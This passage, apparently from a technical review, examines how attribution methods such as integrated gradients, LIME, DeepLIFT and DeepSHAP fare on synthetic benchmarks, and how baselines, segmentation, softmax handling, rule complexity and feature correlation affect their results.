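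Zhang and colleagues don't state how many steps they used. Integrated gradients passed with the correct baseline, so the sum must have included the transitions of many coloured pixels. Part of the failure with the black baseline could still be due to numerical error.

Trained networks usually respond less abruptly. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), whose method also integrates along a path from a black baseline, tested convergence on 1,012 images of one class. It found that the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output was below 1% even with few steps, and the error at 64 steps was negligible. Other models need more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. *XU-RS* (2026) applied integrated gradients to a language model with 128 baselines, using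 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five.

The best protection is to check completeness, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, and to add steps if the scores don't sum to the change in the network's output. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in the total equals the numerical error of the integral for all features together. The check exposes all three faulty sums in the table. But it can miss errors in individual features, because these can cancel. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two colour detectors, and an image has one pixel of each colour, $(255,105,20)$ and $(255,255,130)$. Their distances from the background are 320 and 580. With 450 midpoints, the first pixel gets 0.71 and the second gets 1.29 instead of 1 each, but the total is still exactly 2.

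Estimating the error from the slopes themselves is less reliable here. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound for a sum that uses the start of each step. If $g(\alpha)$ is the quantity to integrate, the sum is $S$ and the true integral is $I$, then

$$|S-I|\;\lesssim\;\tfrac12\sum_i\big|g'(\alpha_i)\big|\,(\alpha_{i+1}-\alpha_i)^2$$

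The method then chooses points that make this bound small. For the orange detector, $g$ is 0 for almost the whole path and then jumps to 362. Its derivative is 0 on both sides of the jump, so the bound is 0 even when the sum returns 0 instead of 1.

### Separating the baseline from the path

Another possible weakness is the straight path, which passes through unseen colours between $(20,20,20)$ and orange even with the correct baseline. In the plain count, the distortion that appears as the pixel leaves the background colour disappears as it reaches orange, so the two contributions cancel. They may not cancel after a nonlinear step such as the softmax.

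Several recent methods therefore use image-generating models to produce curved paths of more natural images. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) point out in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that these methods change three things at once: the kind of baseline, the matching of a particular baseline to each image, and the shape of the path. They varied each of the three separately on two trained classifiers and three sets of photographs.

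Because of completeness, the total stays the same when the endpoints are fixed, so changing the path only moves credit between features. In the orange example, a path that changes red first, then green and finally blue gives all the credit to blue, but the pixel's total is still 1. If a model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, every path gives the same scores.

Without ground truth for photographs, Kavak and Wachinger relied mainly on perturbation scores. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the class probability falls, so lower is better. Insertion adds them first, so higher is better. These are averages over the six combinations of classifier and dataset:

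| Baseline | Path | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Straight | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Noise matched to the image by a generative model | Curved | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| One random noise image | Straight | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| One random noise image | Average of 16 varied paths | 0.099 | 0.417 |
| Average of 16 random noise images | Straight | 0.090 | 0.458 |

A single random noise image, used as the baseline without a generative model, achieved most of the improvement over a black baseline on the deletion score, but less than half of it on the insertion score. It did slightly better on both scores than the matched noise with curved paths. Straightening the curved paths while keeping their endpoints significantly improved 10 of 48 comparisons and significantly worsened 13 for one generative model. For the other model, it improved 33 and worsened 3. Swapping the matched baselines between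 images improved 33 of 96 comparisons and worsened 7, so the matching didn't help either.

This is a careful ablation, but the scores used to judge it have their own problems with altered images. The result also doesn't show that noise is a good baseline in general, because whether a baseline is suitable depends on how the network responds to it. In AttributionLab's colour network, nearly every pixel of a noise image would have an unseen colour, so noise should do at least as badly as black.

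### Choosing which pixels LIME groups together

LIME gives each superpixel one score and copies it to every pixel inside. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of drawing the superpixels. Felzenszwalb's algorithm merges neighbouring regions when the colour difference between them is small compared with the variation inside them. Quickshift links each pixel to a nearby one in a denser cluster of similar positions and colours. SAM (Segment Anything Model) is a large network trained to outline objects.

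The scores partly measure how closely the superpixels fit the patches. Suppose one superpixel contains the whole winning patch plus some surrounding background, LIME gives all its credit to that superpixel, and the score compares positive attributions only. Recall is 1, and precision falls as the superpixel gets larger than the patch:

| Size of the extra background compared with the patch | Precision | F1 |
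|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| One sixth | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| One half | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Equal to the patch | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Under these assumptions, Quickshift's pass at 0.5 and fail at 0.6 would mean its superpixels are between a sixth and a half too large. SAM's pass at 0.6 is close to the best that any method with whole-patch superpixels can do. LIME can't identify the individual coloured pixels because it can't distinguish between pixels in the same superpixel.

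The failure with Felzenszwalb's segmentation therefore comes from a setting and isn't evidence against LIME's regression. Zhang and colleagues conclude that better segmentation is a promising way to improve LIME. This is true if "better" means that the superpixels match the features the network uses. The coloured patches are compact triangles, squares and circles, which suit a model trained to outline objects. Explaining a network that relied on a thin edge or a texture spread over the whole picture would require different superpixels.

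In the follow-up on trained networks, LIME's maps with SAM superpixels looked less noisy and closer to what people would expect, for both VGG16 and a vision transformer. This result can't settle the question because SAM's outlines follow objects regardless of the classifier, so the maps would look tidy even if the classifier relied on something else.

The replacement colour may also have affected the comparison. LIME has to fill the superpixels it switches off, and Zhang and colleagues don't include the fill colour in their list of settings. Common choices are black and the superpixel's average colour. Neither black nor the average of a patch and its background appeared in this network's training images. If they used averages, changing the segmentation also changed the replacement colours, so the ablation didn't isolate the effect of segmentation.

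### Choosing which output DeepLIFT explains

A user can explain either a classifier's probabilities or its logits, the numbers that go into the softmax. XAI-Units, the collection of handcrafted networks by Lee and colleagues, includes a test in which this choice has a clear effect. The test's "uncertainty" network is a linear layer followed by a softmax. Some features are shared, meaning they add the same amount to every logit. They can't affect the probabilities, so they should get zero attribution. The test's mask error is the average squared attribution of these shared features.

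Lee and colleagues tested DeepLIFT with Captum, a popular library of attribution methods for the PyTorch framework:

| DeepLIFT setting | Mask error |
|---|---|
| Probabilities, library default | 62.9 ± 80.5 |
| Logits | 0.991 ± 0.016 |
| Logits with normalisation | 0.000 ± 0.000 |

The normalisation comes from the inventors of DeepLIFT. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on the method, subtracts from each weight the average weight of the same feature over all $n$ classes:

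$$\bar w_{i}=w_{i}-\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}w_{k}$$

A feature with a weight of 2 in every class ends up with a weight of 0. A feature with weights of 3, 0 and 0 in three classes ends up with 2, −1 and −1. The probabilities don't change, because adding the same number to every logit has no effect on a softmax.

According to Lee and colleagues, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest explaining logits when a softmax follows and recommend the normalisation for that case. The library did the reverse, applying a normalisation when the user explained probabilities and none when the user explained logits.

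A two-class network illustrates each case. Its logits are $z_1=s+c$ and $z_2=c$, where $s$ is an ordinary feature and $c$ is a shared one. Both features have a baseline of zero, and the input is $s=2$, $c=3$. The probability of the first class rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.881 at the input.

| Explained output for the first class | $s$ | $c$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 3 | 5 |
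| Logit with normalisation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability, integrated gradients | 0.381 | 0 | 0.381 |
| Probability, Rescale rule on one logit at a time | 0.152 | 0.229 | 0.381 |

The 3 in the first row is the correct attribution for the logit, because the shared feature raises the logit by 3. It is wrong only as an explanation of the probability. This also explains Lee and colleagues' error of 0.991, since shared features with a weight of 1 and a variance of 1 would produce an error of about that size.

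The method in the last row divides the change in the probability, 0.381, by the change in its logit, 5, and ignores the other logit. The scores can be badly wrong when the first logit barely changes. If $c$ is −1.99 instead of 3, that logit changes by only 0.01, but the probability still rises by 0.381. The multiplier is then 38, so $s$ gets about 76.2 and $c$ gets about −75.8. A few such inputs would be enough to produce an average squared error of 62.9, and they probably explain why its standard deviation over five runs was even larger. The scores still add up to 0.381, so a completeness check wouldn't reveal the problem.

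Captum's current source code no longer contains the misplaced normalisation, which was a discrepancy with the paper. However, it still handles a softmax layer one logit at a time, so a shared feature can receive credit when the user explains a probability. Getting a mask error of zero still requires normalised logits.

The handcrafted network made this fault easy to find because the correct answer for the shared features was exactly zero. Trained networks for the same task, run with the same default settings, had a mask error of only 0.002, which would hardly have raised suspicion. But without a second run on the logits, Lee and colleagues might have blamed the 62.9 on DeepLIFT itself.

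Explaining logits without normalisation also makes the explanations easier to manipulate. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes how someone can alter a network so that it adds the same quantity, calculated from the image, to every logit. The probabilities stay the same, and so did the Grad-CAM maps calculated from them, but the maps calculated from the logits were strongly distorted. Subtracting the average logit before computing the gradients should prevent this, because it cancels anything added equally to every logit.

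DeepLIFT software can also make a more basic error, which is to overlook a nonlinear operation. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, part of the documentation for tangermeme, a library for genomic models, explains that programs usually keep a list of nonlinear operations for which they replace the ordinary gradient. If an operation is missing from the list, the program uses its ordinary gradient. In the three-feature example from the start, overlooking the single ReLU would change DeepLIFT's attributions from $(2,\,0.25,\,0.75)$ to $(2,0,0)$. The completeness check does detect this error, because the total falls from 3 to 2. Captum's source code notes that its original approach couldn't detect operations written as function calls instead of layers, and newer code handles many of these.

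### DeepSHAP's wrong signs

Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSHAP usually located the coloured pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Neighbouring pixels of similar colour could get opposite signs, both in AttributionLab and on photographs. They conclude that DeepSHAP can identify relevant features but isn't effective at determining the direction of their contribution.

This conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. According to the appendix, DeepSHAP ran with an all-zero baseline and explained the probability after the softmax. Both settings caused problems for other methods, and Zhang and colleagues didn't report results for DeepSHAP with either one changed.

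The black baseline could produce wrong signs by itself. A pixel of the winning colour replaces the distortion at its position, $w$, with a count of 1, so it contributes $1-w$ to the count. This contribution is negative wherever $w$ is greater than 1. Because $w$ varies with position, neighbouring pixels of the same colour could get opposite signs.

The two settings could also fail in combination. Suppose the black image has a distorted red count of 50 and the real image has a red count of 30, but the probability of red rises from 0 to 1 because the other colours' counts fall even more. A program that handles the softmax one logit at a time would use a multiplier of $1/(-20)=-0.05$, so every red pixel that raises the count would get a negative score. With the true background as the baseline, the red count and the probability of red would both rise, so the multiplier would be positive.

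AttributionLab's black-and-white environment, which has a black background and no softmax on its output, supports the view that the settings matter. When Zhang and colleagues inserted pixels in order of their DeepSHAP scores, they got the best possible result, which requires every white pixel to score higher than every black one. This would have been impossible if any white pixels had negative scores. But the environment removes both possible causes at once and also changes the task, so we can't tell which one was responsible.

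The appendix's list of settings for the colour experiments gives the true background colour as the baseline for integrated gradients and occlusion, but Zhang and colleagues write in the discussion of the results that they chose black. This leaves some doubt about which version of each method appears in the appendix's rankings. The main text clearly compares both baselines, so the direction of that result isn't in question.

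DeepSHAP's high precision is also hard to reconcile with a black baseline. DeepSHAP satisfies completeness too, so background pixels should have received credit for removing the distortion, as they did with integrated gradients. Numerical error may have worsened the result for integrated gradients, which needs a sum over many steps, unlike DeepSHAP. Or DeepSHAP may have used a different baseline from the one listed.

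Isolating the effect of a softmax can be difficult. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) studies layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output backwards through its layers according to fixed rules. To test whether the softmax rule causes errors, the paper compares a version of LRP that sends credit through the attention weights with one that treats these weights as constants. The second version skips both the softmax rule and the rule that divides credit between the attention weights and the values they multiply, so a difference between the two versions could come from either rule.

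The missing experiment for DeepSHAP needs only four runs on the same images, combining each of the two baselines with the probability and the normalised logits. The ground truth for the logits would need new magnitudes, but the expected signs for the winning colour would stay the same. If the wrong signs disappeared whenever the baseline was correct, the baseline would be the cause. If they persisted in all four runs, the runs should be repeated with a second implementation before concluding that the method is at fault.

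## Changing the rule the model follows

Another kind of ablation keeps the attribution method and its settings fixed and changes what the network has learned to do. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduced a benchmark for this, SMERF (Simulated Model Reasoning Evaluation Framework), to test whether methods that succeed when one object decides the label still succeed when several objects interact.

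### A letter, two boxes and seven rules

SMERF's images are 64 by 64 pixels, with white objects on a black background. The objects are a letter (A or B), a 10 by 10 box (Box1) and a 4 by 4 box (Box2), in random positions that don't overlap. The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, which Kim and colleagues call buckets. They labelled the images by seven rules, two simple and five complex:

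| Rule | Label | Buckets used |
|---|---|---|
| Box1 (simple) | 1 if Box1 is present, otherwise 0 | 12 |
| Letter (simple) | 0 for A, 1 for B | 8 |
| Both boxes | 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 | 12 |
| Conditional 1 | With Box2: 1 if Box1 is present, otherwise 0. Without Box2: the letter decides | 10 |
| Conditional 2 | With Box1: 1 if Box2 is present, otherwise 0. Without Box1: the letter decides | 10 |
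| Conditional 3 | With Box2: the letter decides. Without Box2: 1 if Box1 is present, otherwise 0 | 10 |
| Conditional 4 | With Box1: the letter decides. Without Box1: 1 if Box2 is present, otherwise 0 | 10 |

If a rule needs a letter and the image has none, the image has no label, so some rules use fewer than 12 buckets.

Kim and colleagues trained a separate convolutional network for each rule and measured its accuracy on new images from every bucket. Under Conditional 2, an image with Box1 and an A has the label 0, and adding Box2 changes the label to 1. A network that gets both buckets right must be responding to Box2. Because the objects appear in every labelled combination, the network can't use one as a stand-in for another. Shah and colleagues' networks did use such a stand-in when they relied only on the digits.

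Accuracy per bucket ranged from 90% to 100%. The Conditional 3 network averaged 98.8% but got only 90% right in the bucket with both boxes and a B, so overall accuracy alone would not have shown this weakness. Like Zhou and colleagues' accuracy test, the check covers labels but not scores.

For each image, the rule determines which visible objects are relevant. Like Zhou and colleagues, Kim and colleagues used shares of the total attribution as scores. They calculated one share for the relevant objects and another for the irrelevant ones, and the rest falls on the background. A method succeeds if the relevant share is above 0.5 and fails if the irrelevant share is larger than the relevant one. The test doesn't cover images with no relevant object, such as those without Box1 under the Box1 rule.

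### Simple and complex rules

Kim and colleagues tested 15 methods, counting variants. On the simple rules, most had an average relevant share above 0.5. The exceptions were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, and two modified gradients called DeconvNet and guided backpropagation. On the complex rules, the average fell for every method. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP only just reached 0.5, and Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP fell further.

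The black background helps some methods more than others. Input times gradient did well on the simple rules, while the plain gradient did badly. Multiplying by the pixel values leaves the gradient unchanged on the white objects and sets it to zero on the background, which accounts for all of the improvement. Integrated gradients with a black baseline has the same advantage, much as it did in AttributionLab when the baseline matched the background.

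The number of visible objects also mattered when the rule and network stayed the same. Under the Box1 rule, every method had a lower relevant share when a letter was present, and under the letter rule, the same happened when Box1 was present. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a method that gives black pixels zero automatically gets a perfect score when the only visible object is relevant, and adding a second object can only lower that score.

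The trend almost disappeared when Kim and colleagues used a different score, intersection over union. This score takes the pixels with the highest attributions, as many as the relevant objects contain, and divides the area where they overlap those objects by the total area the two cover. In one illustration, each relevant pixel has an attribution of 1, each pixel in an irrelevant object has 0.8, and the background has almost no attribution. The relevant share is 0.75, but intersection over union is 1, the maximum. Extra objects therefore seem to reduce the relevant object's share of the attribution more often than they outrank it.

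### What the average hides

Under Conditional 2, the results varied by bucket. Most methods succeeded on images with a letter and Box2, where the letter determines the model's prediction. All of them failed on images with a letter and either Box1 or both boxes, where the letter is irrelevant.

A heatmap that ignores the model could produce the same pattern. Suppose a map always gives 60% of its attribution to the letter and 40% to any boxes, or everything to whichever kind of object is present:

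| Visible objects | Buckets | Relevant under Conditional 2 | Relevant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 2 | Letter | 1 |
| Letter and Box2 | 2 | Letter | 0.6 |
| Letter and Box1 | 2 | Box1 | 0.4 |
| Letter and both boxes | 2 | Both boxes | 0.4 |
| Box1 | 1 | Box1 | 1 |
| Both boxes | 1 | Both boxes | 1 |
| Average over ten buckets | | | 0.68 |

The average is well above 0.5, although the map contains no information about the rule. The real maps may have been more sensitive to it, but they showed a similar pattern. Thirteen of the 15 methods had their lowest relevant share in the bucket with Box1 and a B, and most of them gave more attribution to the letter than to the box.

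Kim and colleagues also compared integrated gradients maps for the same images under all seven rules. The maps highlighted nearly every object under every rule. In one image, Box1 looked like the most important object even under rules that made it irrelevant there. This is more worrying than a low score for someone trying to find out what a model has learned, because they can't tell from the maps which rule it follows.

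### Why complex rules score worse

The complex rules differ from the simple ones in several ways besides complexity. One is how much the result depends on the definition of attribution. Take an image with Box1 and an A under Conditional 2. The label is 0 because Box1 is present and Box2 isn't, so SMERF counts Box1 as relevant and the letter as irrelevant. But without Box1, the letter A would also give 0. If the output is 0 with either object or both, and $u$ with neither, the Shapley values are $-u/2$ each. The relevant share is then exactly 0.5, so even a perfect calculation of Shapley values would not succeed. With a B instead of an A, the values are

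$$a_{\text{Box1}}=-\frac{1+u}{2},\qquad a_{\text{letter}}=\frac{1-u}{2}$$

and at $u=0.5$ the letter still takes a quarter of the credit. Under the simple rules, Shapley values give irrelevant objects nothing, so there the two definitions agree.

The value of $u$ is uncertain. An image with no objects, which is also the usual black baseline, has no label under Conditional 2, so the network never saw one in training.

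The networks and training sets changed along with the rules. Kim and colleagues used three convolutional layers for the simple rules and four wider ones for the complex rules, because smaller networks couldn't learn the complex rules well enough. The simple rules had 16,000 or 24,000 training images, the both-boxes rule had 36,000 and the conditional rules had 150,000. But performance also dropped on complex rules when they repeated the experiments with two standard architectures, AlexNet and VGG16, so the size of the original networks probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

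*AGOP-IxG* (2026) includes a tabular benchmark that uses the same architecture and number of examples (5,000) for a linear rule, a sparse rule and a rule with interactions. Accuracy varied across the rules, with the networks correctly classifying about 921, 851 and 840 of 1,000 test examples, respectively. Harder rules need more capacity, so an experimenter can hold either the architecture or the accuracy constant, but often not both.

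Object size is another difference. Box2, which is never relevant under the simple rules, covers 16 pixels, while Box1 covers 100. A map that treats all their pixels equally gives Box2 14% of the attribution on the two boxes. Kim and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the average attribution per pixel. Irrelevant objects still sometimes scored higher than relevant ones, and by larger margins on complex rules, so size can't be the full explanation.

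Kim and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes chosen to mislead it. This improved the gradient and SmoothGrad on the simple rules, but every method still did worse on the complex ones.

Finally, they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. The networks were still 93% to 99% accurate, but every method scored far below 0.5 in its worst bucket, even on the simple rules. A background of random noise had a smaller effect. One would expect this kind of drop if the black background had been hiding errors. When Box1 is the only object, the background has 3,996 pixels, so its share of the total attribution reaches one half once each background pixel gets about a fortieth as much as a box pixel.

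### Testing one behaviour at a time

XAI-Units, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues that exposed the DeepLIFT softmax problem, uses smaller rules that each isolate one behaviour. Every tabular test comes with a handcrafted network that follows its rule exactly, and Lee and colleagues trained another network on the same data for comparison. One could also write the rule as an ordinary program, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that a program can only test methods that don't look inside the model.

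The trained networks had three hidden layers of 100 units. The table shows the mean squared error of the attributions, first on handcrafted networks and then on trained ones, averaged over five runs. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders.

| Method | Conflict | Interaction | Meaningful zeros | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 11.899 / 0.953 | 0.094 / 0.066 | 3.287 / 0.066 |
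| Integrated gradients | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.000 / 0.345 | 0.000 / 0.044 | 0.000 / 0.034 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.000 / 0.089 | 0.000 / 0.351 | 0.000 / 0.045 | 0.000 / 0.033 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.000 / 0.218 | 0.010 / 0.045 | 0.010 / 0.034 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.000 / 0.301 | 0.355 / 0.187 | 0.352 / 0.180 |
| LIME, linear | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.000 / 0.247 | 0.064 / 0.072 | 0.064 / 0.063 |

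In the interaction test, a category determines the weight of a number. For example, a credit model might weight salary differently for young and old applicants. Suppose the weight is 1 in category 0 and 3 in category 1, and the input is the number 2 in category 1. The output is 6. Lee and colleagues remove the number first, which reduces the output to 0, and then the category, which changes nothing, so the ground truth is 6 for the number and 0 for the category. Removing the category first would instead give 2 to the number and 4 to the category. Shapley values average the two orders, giving 4 to the number and 2 to the category. The error of 0.073 for Shapley sampling is therefore at least partly due to a difference in definition.

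A value of zero can be meaningful, as a heart rate of 0 is to a doctor. Lee and colleagues write that a method should ideally give such a feature a non-zero score. But their published formula for the ground truth compares the output before and after setting the feature to 0, so the correct attribution for a feature that is already 0 is 0. The test therefore can't penalise a method for giving a meaningful zero a score of 0, and the large error of input times gradient must come from features with non-zero values.

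The AND and OR tests use another definition. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. The baseline is all false if the output is true, and all true if the output is false. The features that differ from the baseline share the change in the output equally. For an OR with three true inputs, the output rises from −1 to 1, so each true input gets 2/3. These equal shares are also the Shapley values for that baseline.

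KernelSHAP has an error of 0.470 on the handcrafted conflict test and Shapley sampling has an error of 0.055, although both estimate the same quantities. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results of KernelSHAP and LIME to fitting a linear model to a nonlinear network. That can't be the whole reason for KernelSHAP, because it is exact even for a nonlinear network when it includes every combination of features. The likely cause is too few samples, and an experimenter could vary the number of samples directly.

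### A conflict that silences a unit

In the conflict test, some features cancel the effect of others. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, give a small example with a single ReLU unit that estimates the risk of a heart attack:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,\;0.9x_1-x_2)$$

Here $x_1=1$ means that the patient has chest pain, and $x_2=1$ means that the pain gets worse with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. When both are present, the sum inside the unit is −0.1 and the output is 0. A small change to either feature leaves the output at 0, so both slopes are 0. On the straight path from $(0,0)$, the sum is $-0.1\alpha$, so the slopes that integrated gradients averages are also 0. DeepLIFT's multiplier is 0 because the output is the same at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

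| Attribution at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | −0.9 |
| Shapley values | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Remove $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Remove $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0 | 0 |

Dejl and colleagues say that $x_2$ counteracts $x_1$, because removing $x_2$ raises the output by 0.9 and then removing $x_1$ lowers it again. XAI-Units uses the same order for its ground truth, removing the cancelling feature first. If it used the opposite order, the zeros from integrated gradients would be correct. A good argument for the chosen order is that a doctor would want to know that two strong signals cancelled out. But Shapley values can't match this ground truth. Their errors in the example are half as large as those of integrated gradients, so their squared errors are a quarter as large. A quarter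 of 0.175 is 0.044, close to the 0.055 that Lee and colleagues measured for Shapley sampling.

Dejl and colleagues propose CAFE, a method that keeps separate positive and negative totals as it works through the network. At its highest sensitivity to conflicts, it gives 0.9 and −0.9 here.

### Why the trained networks did better

On the trained networks, the error of integrated gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060, while Shapley sampling's error rose slightly, from 0.055 to 0.068. Lee and colleagues speculate, without having tested it, that a trained network spreads each conflict over many neurons, so fewer gradients are cut off.

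For integrated gradients, spreading the conflict isn't enough by itself. The method uses only the slopes of the network's function, so it gives the same scores however many neurons compute that function. What could matter is how the network behaves between the inputs in the data. Consider two small networks with a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and a cancelling feature $c$ that is always 0 or 1:

$$f(x,c)=\max(0,\,x-2c),\qquad g(x,c)=\max(0,\,x)-\max(0,\,x+c-1)$$

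Both $f$ and $g$ output $x$ when $c=0$ and 0 when $c=1$, so no test on the data can distinguish them. But when $c=1$, $f$ switches off the unit that carries $x$, whereas $g$ leaves it on and subtracts the same amount with a second unit. If we remove the cancelling feature first, the ground truth at $(1,1)$ is $(1,-1)$ for both.

| Method | Scores for $f$ | Scores for $g$ | Squared error, $f$ / $g$ |
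|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | 1 / 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 / 0.25 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 / 0.25 |
| Shapley values | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 / 0.25 |

Lee and colleagues' results have a similar pattern. On the trained networks, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley sampling had errors between 0.060 and 0.068, and input times gradient had 0.108. This makes $g$ a plausible model of what training produced but doesn't prove that the networks learned it. The trained networks also had a mean squared prediction error of 0.160. If they cancelled features only partly, the remaining slopes could have improved the scores too.

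An ablation could separate these explanations:

1. Build $f$ and $g$ by hand and split each unit into 1, 10 or 100 copies with proportionally smaller output weights. The number of copies shouldn't affect integrated gradients. If the error depends only on whether the network computes $f$ or $g$, the behaviour between data points is the cause.
2. Give the copies different thresholds, so that they switch off one after another along the path, while keeping the outputs on the data fixed. This tests a version of Lee and colleagues' explanation that could affect integrated gradients.
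3. Train networks of several widths to the same prediction error. For each one, count the units that switch off when $c$ changes from 0 to 1, and measure the output at $c=0.5$, which never occurs in the data. See which of the two predicts the attribution error.
4. Calculate the ground truth from each trained network's own outputs, with the same order of removal. An incomplete cancellation then changes the ground truth as well as the scores.

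Dejl and colleagues provide some evidence that silenced units are common. In networks trained on seven tabular datasets, they estimate that 49% of neurons in fully connected networks and 30% in transformers take part in conflicts. They counted inactive neurons with non-zero inputs, which could include neurons that receive only negative contributions and so have no conflict. The estimate also doesn't show how many neurons handle any one conflict.

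### Shapes on textured backgrounds

The image tests in XAI-Units change the rule indirectly, through the training data. Lee and colleagues placed either shapes or dinosaur pictures on textured backgrounds. In the balanced dataset, every combination is equally common, so the background doesn't help predict the class. In the imbalanced dataset, certain objects appear more often on certain backgrounds. Lee and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, then measured the share of attribution that fell on the object and a narrow margin around it. The vision transformer can combine distant parts of an image from its first layer.

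| Method | Convolutional, balanced | Convolutional, imbalanced | Transformer, balanced | Transformer, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Input times gradient | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

The lower shares for imbalanced data may not be errors. Lee and colleagues didn't replace the backgrounds to measure how much each network relied on them, so the correct share is unknown. They suggest that the transformer scored lower on balanced data because nothing in its design favours nearby pixels. It was also less accurate (82%, against 86% for the convolutional network), so it may have learned to use irrelevant parts of the background.

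### AND, OR and XOR

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, tested logical rules by training networks on a family of datasets called ANDOR. A typical dataset has eight inputs: two each for an AND, an OR and an XOR gate, and two that affect nothing. XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. A final gate combines the three results into the label. Each input has two possible values, so there are 256 combinations, and other versions have 4,096 or 65,536. The follow-up, *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025), extended the work to 14 saliency methods and 21 datasets, some with only one kind of gate.

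The test uses the irrelevant inputs as a reference, requiring the needed inputs to score higher than every irrelevant one rather than assuming that a score of 0 means "unimportant". Which inputs are needed depends on the gate and its output. When an AND gate outputs true, all its inputs are needed because they provide complementary information. When it outputs false, one false input is enough, and any others are redundant. OR is the reverse, since one true input is enough to make the output true, but all the inputs are needed when it is false.

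The main results come from small convolutional networks and transformers that classified every test example correctly. No method consistently ranked the needed inputs above the irrelevant ones. Averaged over the two classes, integrated gradients did best but failed on 26% of the examples, compared with 45% for KernelSHAP and 46% for Grad-CAM. These figures somewhat understate how often the methods fail, because Schwenke and Atzmueller chose how to treat each method's negative scores by what worked best on this same measure.

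Many methods did worse when the needed information was complementary than when it was redundant. Some difference would appear even with random scores. Suppose there are two needed inputs and two irrelevant ones. For a true AND, both needed inputs must outrank both irrelevant ones, which random scores achieve one time in six. For an AND with two false inputs, it is enough for either needed input to rank first, which happens half the time. Schwenke and Atzmueller also counted missed inputs individually, which made the difference smaller. Grad-CAM is more interesting because it struggled more with redundant information.

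AND and OR also serve as controls for each other. With inputs coded as −1 and 1, reversing every sign turns AND into OR, so a method that treats the two signs alike should do equally well on both. But integrated gradients had the best average rank on datasets with only AND gates, while LRP-Rollout, which combines attention weights across a transformer's layers, had the best on datasets with only OR gates. The cause could be an asymmetry in the methods, in how the evaluation treats negative scores, or in the trained networks. Running each method on one network and on a copy with its signs reversed would rule out differences between the trained networks as the cause.

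Schwenke and Atzmueller accept that irrelevant inputs may affect the scores of perfectly accurate networks. They suspect that this explains the errors of SHAP-based methods, which should handle such simple rules. Results from the handcrafted networks in XAI-Units support their suspicion for AND and OR. Integrated gradients had an error of 0.000 on both rules when the network followed them exactly, but 0.044 on AND and 0.034 on OR when the network had learned them from data.

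## Changing correlation and noise in the data

Experimenters can also keep the formula for the labels fixed and change how the input features relate to each other. They usually draw the features from a Gaussian distribution in which every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, then repeat the experiment with a larger $\rho$. This distinguishes interventional from conditional filling of absent features, which give the same results when the features are independent.

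### Two features at correlations of 0.2 and 0.8

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the model be $f(x)=2x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. At the input $(2,2)$ the output is 4, and the average output is 0.

Suppose we know only that $x_2=2$. Interventional filling leaves $x_1$ at its average, so the expected output stays at 0. Conditional filling uses the fact that the expected value of $x_1$ is now $\rho x_2$, which raises the expected output to $4\rho$. If $x_2$ comes first, it therefore adds $4\rho$ and $x_1$ adds the rest. If $x_1$ comes first, it adds 4 and $x_2$ adds nothing. The averages over the two orders are

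$$a_1=4-2\rho,\qquad a_2=2\rho$$

| Correlation | Interventional Shapley values | Conditional Shapley values | How unusual $(0,2)$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 0 |
| 0.2 | (4, 0) | (3.6, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | (4, 0) | (2.4, 1.6) | 2.7 |

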